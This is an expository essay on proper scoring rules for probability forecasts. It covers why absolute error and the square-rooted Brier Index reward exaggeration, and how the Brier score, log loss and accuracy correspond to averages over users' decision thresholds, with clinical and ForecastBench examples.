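An honest forecaster's expected loss doesn't show whether a score is proper. That loss is $2q(1-q)$ under both absolute error and Brier's original score, which is twice the modern one, but only Brier's score is proper.

If we fix the report at 0.7 and let the belief $q$ vary, the expected loss is a straight line in $q$, because it is a weighted average of two fixed losses. Under the doubled Brier score, the line runs from 0.98 at $q=0$ to 0.18 at $q=1$. It touches the honest curve, which gives the expected loss of reporting $q$ itself, at $q=0.7$ and lies above it everywhere else. Anyone who believes a different probability therefore expects to lose more by reporting 0.7 than by reporting that belief. Under absolute error, the line runs from 0.7 to 0.3 and crosses the honest curve at $q=0.7$. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it lies below the curve, so a forecaster who believes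 0.6 expects to lose 0.48 by saying so and only 0.46 by saying 0.7.

A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage turns this picture into a complete description. (This is the John McCarthy who designed the programming language Lisp.) For yes-or-no questions, and apart from some technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when its straight lines are tangents to a curve $H(q)$ that never bends upward. It is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. Anyone can therefore make a proper score by drawing such a curve and reading off the losses. In the convention used here, with lower losses better, the recipe is

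$$\ell(r,1)=H(r)+(1-r)H'(r),\qquad \ell(r,0)=H(r)-rH'(r).$$

The recipe turns $H(r)=r(1-r)$, whose slope is $1-2r$, into the Brier score, with a loss of $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. It turns the entropy into log loss.

Infinitely many other scores reward an honest probability. Buja and colleagues derive one from boosting, a method of building a strong classifier out of many weak ones. Boosting programs minimize a loss that does not look like a score for probabilities, but after a change of scale it becomes $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ if the event happens and $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ if it does not. This score is strictly proper. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.65 if the event happens and 1.53 if it does not.

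### Why the square?

Absolute error and the Brier score are both powers of the distance between forecast and outcome, so it is natural to ask what other powers would do. Let the loss be $|y-r|^\alpha$ for some positive $\alpha$. The expected loss is

$$L(r;q)=q(1-r)^\alpha+(1-q)r^\alpha.$$

For $\alpha$ above 1 this is a smooth valley with one lowest point. Setting the slope to zero gives $q(1-r)^{\alpha-1}=(1-q)r^{\alpha-1}$, and rearranging gives the best report in terms of odds, the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no:

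$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}}.$$

Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, derive this formula for forecasts of a quantity such as temperature, where the forecaster gives the probability that the quantity stays below each level. The formula applies to each level as a yes-or-no question.

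For a forecaster who believes 70% the best reports are:

| Power $\alpha$ | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.57 |

Squared error is the only score in this family that always rewards an honest report. The exponent $1/(\alpha-1)$ equals 1 only when $\alpha$ is 2, so under any other power the best report differs from the forecaster's belief unless that belief is 0, one half or 1. Powers between 1 and 2 reward exaggeration. Powers above 2 penalize large misses so heavily that they reward hedging toward one half, and as $\alpha$ grows the best report approaches one half for any belief strictly between 0 and 1. At a power of 3, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.122 for reporting 0.70 and 0.110 for reporting 0.60.

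Plotted against the reported probability, the expected penalty forms a valley when the error is raised to a power above 1 and a hill when the power is below 1. The hill's lowest points are at reports of 0 and 1. Absolute error has a power of exactly 1, so its plot is a straight line.

If a score raises the error to a power above 1 other than 2, a grader who knows how forecasters respond to it can still recover their beliefs from their reports, because different beliefs lead to different best reports. At a power of 3, for example, squaring the odds of a 60% report gives the odds of the forecaster's belief, which is about 69%. The grader can't do this under absolute error, because beliefs of 51% and 99% both lead to a report of 100%.

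### Where accuracy stands

The expected 0-1 loss at a threshold of one half takes only two values:

$$L(r;q)=\begin{cases}1-q & \text{if } r>\tfrac12\\ q & \text{if } r\le\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Under the 0-1 loss, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected loss of 0.30 for any report above one half and 0.70 for any other report. The honest report is among the best, so the loss is proper, but it is not strictly proper because 0.51 and 1 do just as well. In the tangent picture, the honest curve rises in a straight line from 0 to one half, then falls in a straight line back to 0. The tangent at any point inside one of these segments runs along the whole segment.

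Gneiting and Raftery give the 0-1 score as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper, and Buja and colleagues call it "non-strict". A forecaster judged by accuracy has no reason to lie about a 70% belief, but also no reason to work out whether it is 70% or 90%. Any small outside incentive would be enough to change the reported probability. For example, a forecaster whose client likes confident advisers could report 90% instead of 70% without lowering their expected accuracy.

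Accuracy is proper only because its threshold is one half. If the threshold were 0.6 and every error still counted the same, a forecaster who believes 55% would do better to report 65%. The honest report would count as no and be wrong 55% of the time, while 65% would count as yes and be wrong 45% of the time. The same problem arises at any threshold other than one half, unless the grader weights false alarms and misses differently to match.

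This also explains why absolute error, which equals the 0-1 loss averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, does not reward an honest probability. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, the report counts as yes at the 70% of thresholds below it and is wrong there 30% of the time. At the other 30% of thresholds it counts as no and is wrong 70% of the time. The expected error is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. Reporting 100% counts as yes at every threshold, which lowers the expected error to 0.3.

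### Is accuracy improper?

The biostatistician Frank Harrell (2017) wrote in his blog post *Damage Caused by Classification* that accuracy is "an improper scoring rule". He argued that people can get the best accuracy "by choosing the wrong predictive features and giving them the wrong weights".

His evidence was a simulation of 400 patients, 57% of whom had the event. He built in strong effects of age and sex, then fitted four models, using age, sex, both and neither. In a standard test based on the likelihood, which is closely related to log loss, both age and sex mattered. But the model using only age had the highest accuracy. The model using neither variable predicted the event for every patient and was right 57.3% of the time, only slightly less often than the model using only sex.

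Brehmer and Gneiting replied in *Properization* that misclassification error, another name for the average 0-1 loss, is proper, contrary to "claims of impropriety in the blogosphere". A footnote links to Harrell's posts. In the same passage, they acknowledged that the measure has serious limitations and that Harrell had argued this persuasively in a 2015 book.

Brehmer and Gneiting are right about the definition. The two-line formula above shows that no forecaster can expect to improve accuracy by stating something other than the true probability. A later version of Harrell's post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, says instead that accuracy is "not a strictly proper scoring rule", although its title still includes "improper". Similarly, scikit-learn's *SLEP025*, a proposal to stop using accuracy as the default score for classifiers,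 gives as a reason that accuracy is not strictly proper.

Most of Harrell's complaint still holds after the correction, and the simulation still shows what he intended, though for a different reason. With the effects he built in, the chance of the event passes one half at age 50 for women and at about 31 for men. A model that ignores sex has to use one cutoff age for everybody, somewhere between the two. If the cutoff is 41, the model predicts the less likely outcome for men between 31 and 41 and for women between 41 and 50.

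For those patients, the chance of the event is between 41% and 60%, so even the better answer is right at most 60% of the time. Knowing the true probabilities would give higher accuracy on average over many samples, but among 400 patients luck can easily reverse such a small advantage. For everyone outside those two groups, knowing a patient's sex improves the predicted probability without changing the answer, so it doesn't raise accuracy.

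Accuracy can fail to identify the right model in two ways. A wrong model can tie with the right one even with unlimited data, if both put each person on the same side of the threshold. A wrong model can also win by chance in a finite sample. That can happen under any score, but accuracy discards most of the evidence that would help to tell the models apart.

Harrell also objected to the jump in accuracy at the threshold, and that objection is valid. In another of his examples, researchers reported an accuracy of 0.97 where 98% of cases were positive, so predicting positive every time would have been more accurate. The problem there is the missing baseline, not the threshold, and it is just as easy to leave out the baseline when reporting a Brier score.

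### Repairing absolute error

Brehmer and Gneiting mainly discuss properization, a general method for repairing improper scores. The new score takes the forecaster's stated belief, converts it into the report that would have the best expected score under the old score if that belief were true, and applies the old score to that report. A false belief is therefore converted into the report that suits it, which by construction is no better for the forecaster than the report that suits the true belief, so the forecaster can't expect to gain by lying.

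Applying the method to absolute error gives exactly the 0-1 loss. If a forecaster says 0.7, the best report for that belief is 1, so the grader replaces 0.7 with 1 and computes the distance to the outcome. That distance is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not. If a forecaster says 0.3, the grader replaces it with 0.

The repair thus removes the sensitivity to confidence that might have been a reason to prefer absolute error. Absolute error gives different scores to 0.51 and 0.99, but a forecaster who understands it will round both to 1 before reporting them. If the grader does the rounding instead, the score is equivalent to accuracy.

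*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same fix for quantities such as wind speed. The forecaster gives a probability distribution, and the grader measures absolute error from its median, which is a proper score. For a yes-or-no event the median is 0 or 1, so this score is also equivalent to accuracy.

A repaired score can be strictly proper. In the power family with $\alpha$ above 1, forecasters with different beliefs have different optimal reports, so under the repaired version only stating the true belief gives the best expected score. With a power of 3, a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 would state 0.7, and the grader would convert it to 0.60 and cube its distance from the outcome.

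Brehmer and Gneiting also repair a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models, which adds the squared error of a forecast to its stated variance. Forecasters scored this way do best by stating zero variance, even when they are uncertain, because any stated variance adds to the loss. The repaired criterion is squared error alone.

Some scores cannot be repaired because they have no best report. One example is the linear score, which gives a forecaster the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) they assigned to what happened. For yes-or-no questions, it equals 1 minus the absolute error. For a continuous quantity, Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve gets a higher expected score by claiming that the outcome will fall in a narrow band around the curve's centre. Narrowing the band always raises the expected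 score further, so there is no best report to convert the belief into.

### The Brier Index

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute turned a proper score into an improper one by taking its square root. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It had been reporting Brier scores, which readers found hard to interpret. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, but few people could say whether 0.017 was a large gap.

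The institute's Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a new headline number:

$$\text{Brier Index}=\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times100\%.$$

The square root undoes the squaring, and subtracting from 1 makes higher scores better. Someone who always says 50% scores 50%, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100%. Superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. A forecaster who gave a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not would also score 70.6%.

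The index always moves in step with the Brier score, but that does not make it strictly proper, contrary to what Kučinskas and colleagues wrote. Waghmare and Ziegel list changes that leave a proper score proper, such as multiplying it by a positive constant or adding something that depends only on the outcome. The index takes the square root of the Brier score, which is neither of these changes.

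Readers pointed out the error, and the institute published a correction on 5 March 2026. With a single question, the Brier score is $(r-y)^2$ and its square root is $|r-y|$, so the Brier Index is $1-|r-y|$ expressed as a percentage. This is equivalent to scoring by absolute error, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% maximizes their expected score by reporting 100%.

With more questions the problem fades. The index takes the square root of an average, and an average over many questions varies little from its expected value. For a nearly fixed number, making the number smaller and making its square root smaller come to the same thing. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated the best report when the true probability is 70% on every question and the questions are independent, and found it very close to the truth by ten questions. Solving the same problem for smaller numbers of questions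 shows how quickly the incentive changes:

| Independent questions | Best report for a 70% belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 72% |

Independence between questions matters. If ten questions all depend on the same election, they resolve together, the average behaves like a single question, and the best report is 100% again. ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds of questions across many subjects and time horizons, so the distortion there should be very small.

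Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores, which compare a forecaster with the base rate, are generally improper even when they are built from a proper score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Another author claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper, but Gneiting and Raftery rejected the claim.

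Because of the square root, a steady fall in the Brier score appears as an accelerating rise in the Brier Index, so a straight line drawn through past results gives a different forecast on each scale. Kučinskas and colleagues found that the projected date for AI systems to match superforecasters moved from March 2027 to May 2027 when they switched to the Brier Index. Both dates now look late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

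The correction did not change the ForecastBench ranking. The institute averages the Brier scores and then takes the square root, so the system with the lowest average Brier score always has the highest index. If it had computed the index for each question and then averaged, it would have ranked the systems by mean absolute error, and the order would generally have been different.

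## What decisions does each score stand for?

People usually use forecasts to make decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient or grit a road. They risk both false alarms (acting unnecessarily) and misses (failing to act when it mattered). Combining many such mistakes into one number requires weighing false alarms against misses, whether or not this is intended.

### From costs to a threshold

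Suppose a false alarm costs $A$, a miss costs $M$, and right decisions cost nothing. If the event has probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)A$ on average and not acting costs $pM$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{A}{A+M}=c.$$

The number $c$ is the cost proportion. With calibrated forecasts, the best threshold is $c$.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses the example of a cancer surgeon deciding whether to remove nearby lymph nodes in case the cancer has spread to them. Removing the nodes is a fairly mild procedure, while missing the spread lets the cancer come back. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless removal, $c$ is 1/20, or 5%. If a needless removal counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm for a patient with an 8% risk of spread is 0.92 if the surgeon removes the nodes and $0.08\times19=1.52$ if the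 surgeon leaves them, so the surgeon should remove them. At a 3% risk the figures are 0.97 and 0.57, so the surgeon should leave them. A surgeon who used a threshold of one half would leave the nodes even at a 45% risk, where the expected harm is 8.55, compared with 0.55 for removing them.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that Angstrom devised for weather warnings in 1922. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the storm comes, and an unprotected storm costs $L$. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes $C$ and a miss wastes $L-C$, so the cost proportion is $C/L$. If protection costs 5 and the loss is 100, a miss wastes 95, which is 19 times what a false alarm wastes, so the cost proportion is again 5%.

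The rule can fail badly if the forecasts are not calibrated. In Kolassa's 64 forecasts, two of the eight events with a forecast of 0 happened. Someone for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 10%, so they would do nothing on those eight occasions and lose 18, counting a false alarm as 1. If they had acted every time, they would have lost 6. Flores and colleagues assume that people still put the threshold at $c$ because they take the forecasts at face value, so the effect of bad calibration is included in those people's losses.

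### Averaging over people with different costs

A forecaster often doesn't know who will use the forecast. The same chance of rain reaches a builder about to pour concrete and somebody choosing shoes. One way to grade it is to average over users. Put everyone on a common scale, where a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$, and let each user act when $p$ exceeds their own $c$. The user's loss is

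$$L_c(p,y)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>c\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Now double this loss and integrate over all $c$ from 0 to 1. If the event does not happen, everyone with $c$ below $p$ has acted needlessly. If it does happen, everyone with $c$ at or above $p$ has missed it. So

$$y=0:\ \int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2,\qquad y=1:\ \int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2.$$

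Both cases together give

$$(p-y)^2=\int_0^1 2\,L_c(p,y)\,dc.$$

The Brier score is the average loss in a population where every cost proportion is equally common and each person uses their own as the decision threshold. The loss is scaled so that the costs of a false positive and a false negative add up to 2.

Published versions differ by that factor of 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues let the costs add up to 2, so when the two costs are equal, each error costs 1, as in the error rate. On that scale the plain average over $c$ is the Brier score. Flores and colleagues let the costs add up to 1, but their Theorem 2.4 still equates the plain average with the Brier score. A forecast of one half is a counterexample, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a plain average of 0.125. The proof of the more general result in their appendix correctly includes the 2. The slip doesn't change any ranking, but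 it matters if the score is read as a cost.

If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $r$, the error changes the decisions only of people whose $c$ lies between $q$ and $r$, and each of them loses $|c-q|$ on average. Integrating these losses over $c$ and doubling the result gives $(r-q)^2$, the penalty for misreporting under the Brier score.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example in which the true risk is 10%. A model that predicts 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a model that predicts 25% has 0.1125, so the first scores better, although many people would prefer the second. Relying on the first model leads to wrong decisions for people with thresholds below 10%, who especially want to avoid missing a case, while relying on the second does so for people with thresholds between 10% and 25%. A surgeon with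 a threshold of 5% would therefore decide wrongly only with the first model, even though it has the better score.

Each user's loss depends on the forecast only through whether it exceeds $c$. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate the Brier score when the evaluator cannot see a classifier's probabilities. The evaluator draws a threshold at random, asks whether the probability is above it, and computes the loss from the yes-or-no answer. Averaging over many cases gives an unbiased estimate, though a noisier one than the probabilities themselves would give.

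### Log loss and accuracy

Nothing forces us to count all cost proportions equally. With a weight $w(c)$ for each, the loss becomes

$$\ell(p,y)=\int_0^1 w(c)\,L_c(p,y)\,dc,$$

and the Brier score is the case $w(c)=2$. Log loss has the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, because

$$\int_0^p\frac{c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln(1-p),\qquad \int_p^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln p.$$

This weight grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 or 1, so log loss mostly reflects people for whom one kind of error is much worse than the other. Flores and colleagues point out that the weight is uniform on the log-odds scale, so people for whom a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm count as much in total as people for whom it is 10 to 100 times as bad, and so on without end. This is why a forecast of 0 for an event that happens has an infinite log loss. A forecast of 0 misleads everyone, whereas any higher forecast, however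 small, would have led somebody to take precautions.

Accuracy puts all its weight on one point. Someone with $c=\tfrac12$ loses one half per error, so a weight of 2 there and none elsewhere gives exactly the 0-1 loss. Here are the weights for several cost proportions, with the boosting score from the previous section for comparison:

| Cost proportion | A miss is worse by | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Boosting score |
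|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 times | 0 | 2 | 101 | 508 |
| 0.05 | 19 times | 0 | 2 | 21 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 4 times | 0 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.50 | equally bad | all of it | 2 | 4 | 4 |

According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that any sufficiently regular proper score for yes-or-no questions is a mixture of these losses with nonnegative weights, apart from terms that don't depend on the forecast. Conversely, every such mixture is proper, because an honest forecast puts every user on the right side of their own threshold, so no other forecast can do better for any of them. If some range of $c$ has no weight, the forecaster can move the forecast within that range without penalty, so the score is not strictly proper. In the tangent picture, $w(c)$ measures how sharply the honest forecaster's curve $H$ bends at $c$. $H$ bends equally everywhere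 for the Brier score and only at one half for accuracy.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same three weightings and calls all of them "pathological". It argues that log loss rewards performance where one kind of error is almost harmless and a trivial policy would do, that the Brier score isn't based on any view about how bad each kind of error is, and that accuracy requires the two kinds to be exactly equally bad. The criticism of log loss seems too strong for rare events. If a disaster has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, only people for whom a missed disaster is far worse than a false alarm have a real decision to make, and log loss is the only one of the three that gives them much weight.

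### The value of knowing one's costs

Absolute error is not one of these mixtures. A loss of $p$ when the event does not happen requires the weight $1/c$, and a loss of $1-p$ when it does requires the weight $1/(1-c)$. These weights are equal only at $c = 1/2$.

The random-threshold identity implies that the mean absolute error is the average loss of people with the same even spread of costs, but who pick their thresholds at random. The loss is again measured on the scale where the two costs add up to 2.

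Since $|y-p|$ lies between 0 and 1, squaring it can't make it larger, and the mean absolute error is never below the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues read the gap as the gain from knowing one's costs when the time comes to decide, and using them. For a single forecast the gap has a simple form:

$$|y-p|-(y-p)^2=p(1-p),$$

whichever way the question turns out. For Kolassa's forecasts the gap is $0.359-0.199=0.160$. It is largest at forecasts of one half and vanishes at 0 and 1, where everybody does the same thing whatever their threshold.

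Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the inequality holds however good or bad the forecasts are, but a random threshold is a weak baseline. If users with the same spread of costs all fixed the threshold at one half, their average loss would be the error rate, which is 0.281 for Kolassa's forecasts. Setting thresholds according to their costs would lower that loss by 0.082, about half the reduction relative to a random threshold. With other forecasts, it can raise the loss. If a timid forecaster says 60% for events that always happen and 40% for events that never do, a fixed threshold of one half is never wrong, while people who set their own thresholds lose 0.16 on average.

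### When accuracy is the right score

Accuracy is the right score for someone who makes a yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold of one half and for whom both mistakes are equally bad. Sorting photographs into cats and dogs might qualify, as might a quiz with no penalty for guessing. If the costs of mistakes vary but users see only the yes-or-no answer, the error rate is still the average loss under an even spread of costs, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed. That argument no longer applies once users can see the probability and set their own threshold.

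Flores and colleagues think the conditions rarely hold. In criminal sentencing, accuracy counts a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal systems reject. In prostate cancer screening, a miss can mean death and a needless treatment can mean erectile dysfunction. On their cost model, a cost proportion of one half counts needless treatment as half as bad as a miss for every patient. Using accuracy also requires the share of positive cases to be the same in use as in testing, since a classifier that makes few errors on healthy people and many on sick ones will be less accurate as sickness becomes more common.

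In some decisions, capacity sets the threshold, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is. A clinic with 50 places takes the 50 patients at highest risk. For such decisions, Flores and colleagues recommend other measures, such as the share of those 50 patients who turn out to need a place.

### Costs no doctor has

The Brier score allows for one mistake being worse than the other, but it gives equal weight to every threshold, including those nobody in a given field uses. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) notes that a threshold of 90% counts as much as one of 5%, even for somebody who uses only one of them. Half of the weight goes to thresholds between 25% and 75%, where neither mistake is more than three times as bad as the other. A twentieth goes to the surgeon's threshold of 5% and the lower thresholds of people who fear a miss even more.

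Assel and colleagues tested what this does to medical comparisons. In their main example 20% of patients have the disease, and a doctor can choose between two tests. The sensitive test catches 95% of the sick and clears 50% of the healthy. The specific test catches 50% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy. Per 1,000 patients, the tests and two cruder policies work out as follows:

| Policy | Misses | Needless treatments | All errors | Cost if a miss counts 19 |
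|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 410 | 590 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 140 | 1,940 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |

If we treat a test result as a forecast of 0 or 1, the Brier score is just the error rate. The specific test scores better than the sensitive one, 0.14 against 0.41, even though it does patients more than three times as much harm. Treating no one also scores far better than treating everyone. These results count against accuracy as much as against the Brier score, but the specific test still has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, when Assel and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with calibrated risks. After a negative result on the specific test, a patient still has a risk of nearly 12%. A surgeon with a 5% threshold would operate anyway, so the specific test is useless to that surgeon.

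Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which counts the sick people treated and subtracts a charge for each healthy one:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{sick and treated}}{n}-\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\text{healthy and treated}}{n}.$$

At a threshold of 5%, net benefit is 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one. At 20%, where a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, it is 0.09 for both tests. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor reads it over the range of thresholds that makes sense for the treatment.

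Net benefit and the losses behind the Brier score are less opposed than this suggests. If $\pi$ is the share of sick patients and $R(c)$ is the average of $L_c$ at a threshold of $c$, then

$$\text{net benefit}=\pi-\frac{R(c)}{1-c}.$$

For the sensitive test, $R$ at 5% is $0.05\times0.4+0.95\times0.01=0.0295$, which gives 0.169 again. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove the equivalent relation on the scale where costs add to 2 and conclude that the two measures pick the same model at any one threshold. They can disagree only when someone combines several thresholds.

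Millard and colleagues then ask what each measure assumes when someone combines results across thresholds. Net benefit treats the harm of a miss as the same at every threshold. The Brier score instead keeps the sum of the harms from a miss and a false alarm fixed, so the harm of a miss falls linearly as the threshold rises. In prostate screening, younger men have lower thresholds for a biopsy because they have more years to gain, and older men face more complications. A miss therefore does less harm and a false alarm more as the threshold rises, which fits the Brier pattern better. But Millard and colleagues doubt that one harm falls exactly as fast as the other rises.

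Assel and colleagues object only to using Brier scores to decide which test or model doctors should adopt. They have used Brier scores in the early stages of building models. They left out versions of the score with unequal penalties because they knew of nobody who used them in practice.

### A score for plausible costs

Flores and colleagues reply with such a version. If doctors agree that sensible thresholds lie between $a$ and $b$, the evaluator can average over that range alone, and the calculation is short. Move every forecast below $a$ up to $a$ and every forecast above $b$ down to $b$, a step known as clipping. Then compute the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same clipping, and divide by $b-a$:

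$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big[\overline{(y-\text{clip}(p))^2}-\overline{(y-\text{clip}(y))^2}\Big].$$

The bars stand for averages over all cases. The formula comes from restricting the integral for the Brier score to thresholds from $a$ to $b$. It gives the average loss, scaled so that the losses from a miss and a needless treatment add up to 2 at each threshold. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, a forecast of 0 scores 1.75 if the patient is sick, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.25 if the patient is healthy, so a miss counts seven times as much as a needless treatment.

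On the examples of Assel and colleagues, the clipped score is 0.12 for the sensitive test, 0.18 for the specific test, 0.20 for treating everyone and 0.35 for treating no one. It ranks the sensitive test first, as net benefit does, but it ranks the specific test above treating everyone, while net benefit at 5% reverses that order. Flores and colleagues explain that treating everyone is a poor policy near the 20% end of the range, where its net benefit is zero.

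These four figures are easy to verify from the counts per 1,000 patients, but some other rows in their reproduction look wrong. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score (0.17) than the one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15), although both use the same information. That is very unlikely with a strictly proper score and a million simulated patients. Assel and colleagues reported 0.139 and 0.154, respectively.

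Flores and colleagues also tried the clipped score on real records from breast cancer screening. Doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to prevent cancer when a woman's risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one whose training they had adjusted to a 2% threshold. The adjusted model was the worst over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its clipped score was about 18% lower than theirs.

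The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives no weight to thresholds outside the range. With a range of 5% to 20%, a forecaster has no reason to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, so the forecasts may mislead anyone who later reads them for another purpose. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead spreads the weight over all cost proportions, with a peak near the plausible ones. Flores and colleagues object that experts can name a sensible range but can't easily say how quickly the weight should fall off outside it.

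Schneider and colleagues also choose weights to match plausible costs, and they extend the idea to other kinds of decision. In one test they ranked forecasting models for a wind farm that sells its electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if it produces more or less than it promised. They compared each measure's ranking with a ranking by the money the models would have made, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Their two measures had a median agreement of 0.16, against 0.09 for squared error and −0.16 for log loss. Even 0.16 is weak agreement, and the range over repeated samples included zero for every measure.

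### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find which scores researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL. The most common score at CHIL, appearing in 78.8%, was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

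The accuracy figures are probably sound, since the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand and found the AI model reliable on that point. The Brier figure is less certain. The instructions told the model to look for Brier scores, but the list of names it could use in its summary had only "mse", for mean squared error. In their discussion, Flores and colleagues also use the same two percentages for proper scores as a group, one for all three conferences and the other for ICML alone, but proper scores are rare on either reading.

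The survey by Flores and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that the measures researchers use don't match the decisions their classifiers serve. Results from a second, stronger AI model suggested that most of the decisions were independent, with no fixed number of places to fill, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. They also did not record how harmful a false alarm or a miss would be in each paper's application, which is needed to judge whether accuracy was the wrong choice there.

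## When do the scores rank two forecasters the same way?

Most of the surveyed papers reported accuracy, and few reported the Brier score. The choice of score changes a paper's conclusions only if the two scores rank the models differently.

The scores cannot favor different forecasters on a single yes-or-no question. Absolute error, the Brier score and log loss all fall as a forecaster puts more probability on the actual outcome, and the 0-1 loss never rises. So a forecaster who puts more probability than another on the actual outcome of every question does better on the first three scores and at least ties on accuracy. The scores can favor different forecasters only if each forecaster puts more probability than the other on the actual outcome of at least one question.

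With three or more possible answers, accuracy can rank two forecasters differently from squared error and log loss even on a single question. Suppose forecast A gives the true answer 0.40 and two wrong answers 0.30 each, while forecast B gives the true answer 0.49 and the wrong answers 0.51 and 0. A scores higher on accuracy because only A gives the true answer the highest probability. But B has the lower summed squared error (0.52 against 0.54) and the lower log loss (0.71 against 0.92).

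Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, argues that a score for choosing between versions of a classifier should always rate a correct forecast above an incorrect one, and adds a penalty for a wrong top answer. With three answers, the worst correct forecast is a nearly even split, with a summed squared error just under 2/3. The best incorrect forecast puts nearly one half on the truth and slightly more on a rival, for an error just over 1/2. Any penalty above 1/6 is therefore enough to rate every correct forecast above every incorrect one, and an earlier published penalty was four times that size. With two answers, squared error already does this without a penalty. The new score is still strictly proper, because the penalty is a multiple of the 0-1 loss, but like that loss it jumps where the top answer changes.

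### Forecasts of 0 and 1, and calibrated forecasts

If every forecast is 0 or 1, the error rate, the mean absolute error and the Brier score are the same number. Log loss is infinite for anyone who has made a mistake, so it cannot rank forecasters who have each made at least one.

Absolute error and the Brier score also rank calibrated forecasters the same way. On the questions that a calibrated forecaster gives a probability $p$, the average absolute error is $2p(1-p)$ and the average Brier score is $p(1-p)$, the same as the expected losses of an honest report. A calibrated forecaster's mean absolute error is therefore exactly twice their Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this and interpret it to mean that, with calibrated forecasts, people who choose their thresholds at random lose twice as much as people who set them by their misclassification costs. They also show that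 a calibrated forecaster's total absolute error is the same on the yes questions as on the no questions. Kolassa's 64 forecasts narrowly fail this check, with totals of 11 and 12.

### Blurred forecasts

In 1983, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg found a condition under which every proper score ranks two calibrated forecasters the same way. The condition holds when one forecaster is at least as informative as the other, meaning that blurring the first one's forecasts could produce the second one's. Blurring means replacing each forecast with a random draw whose odds depend only on that forecast, not on the outcome.

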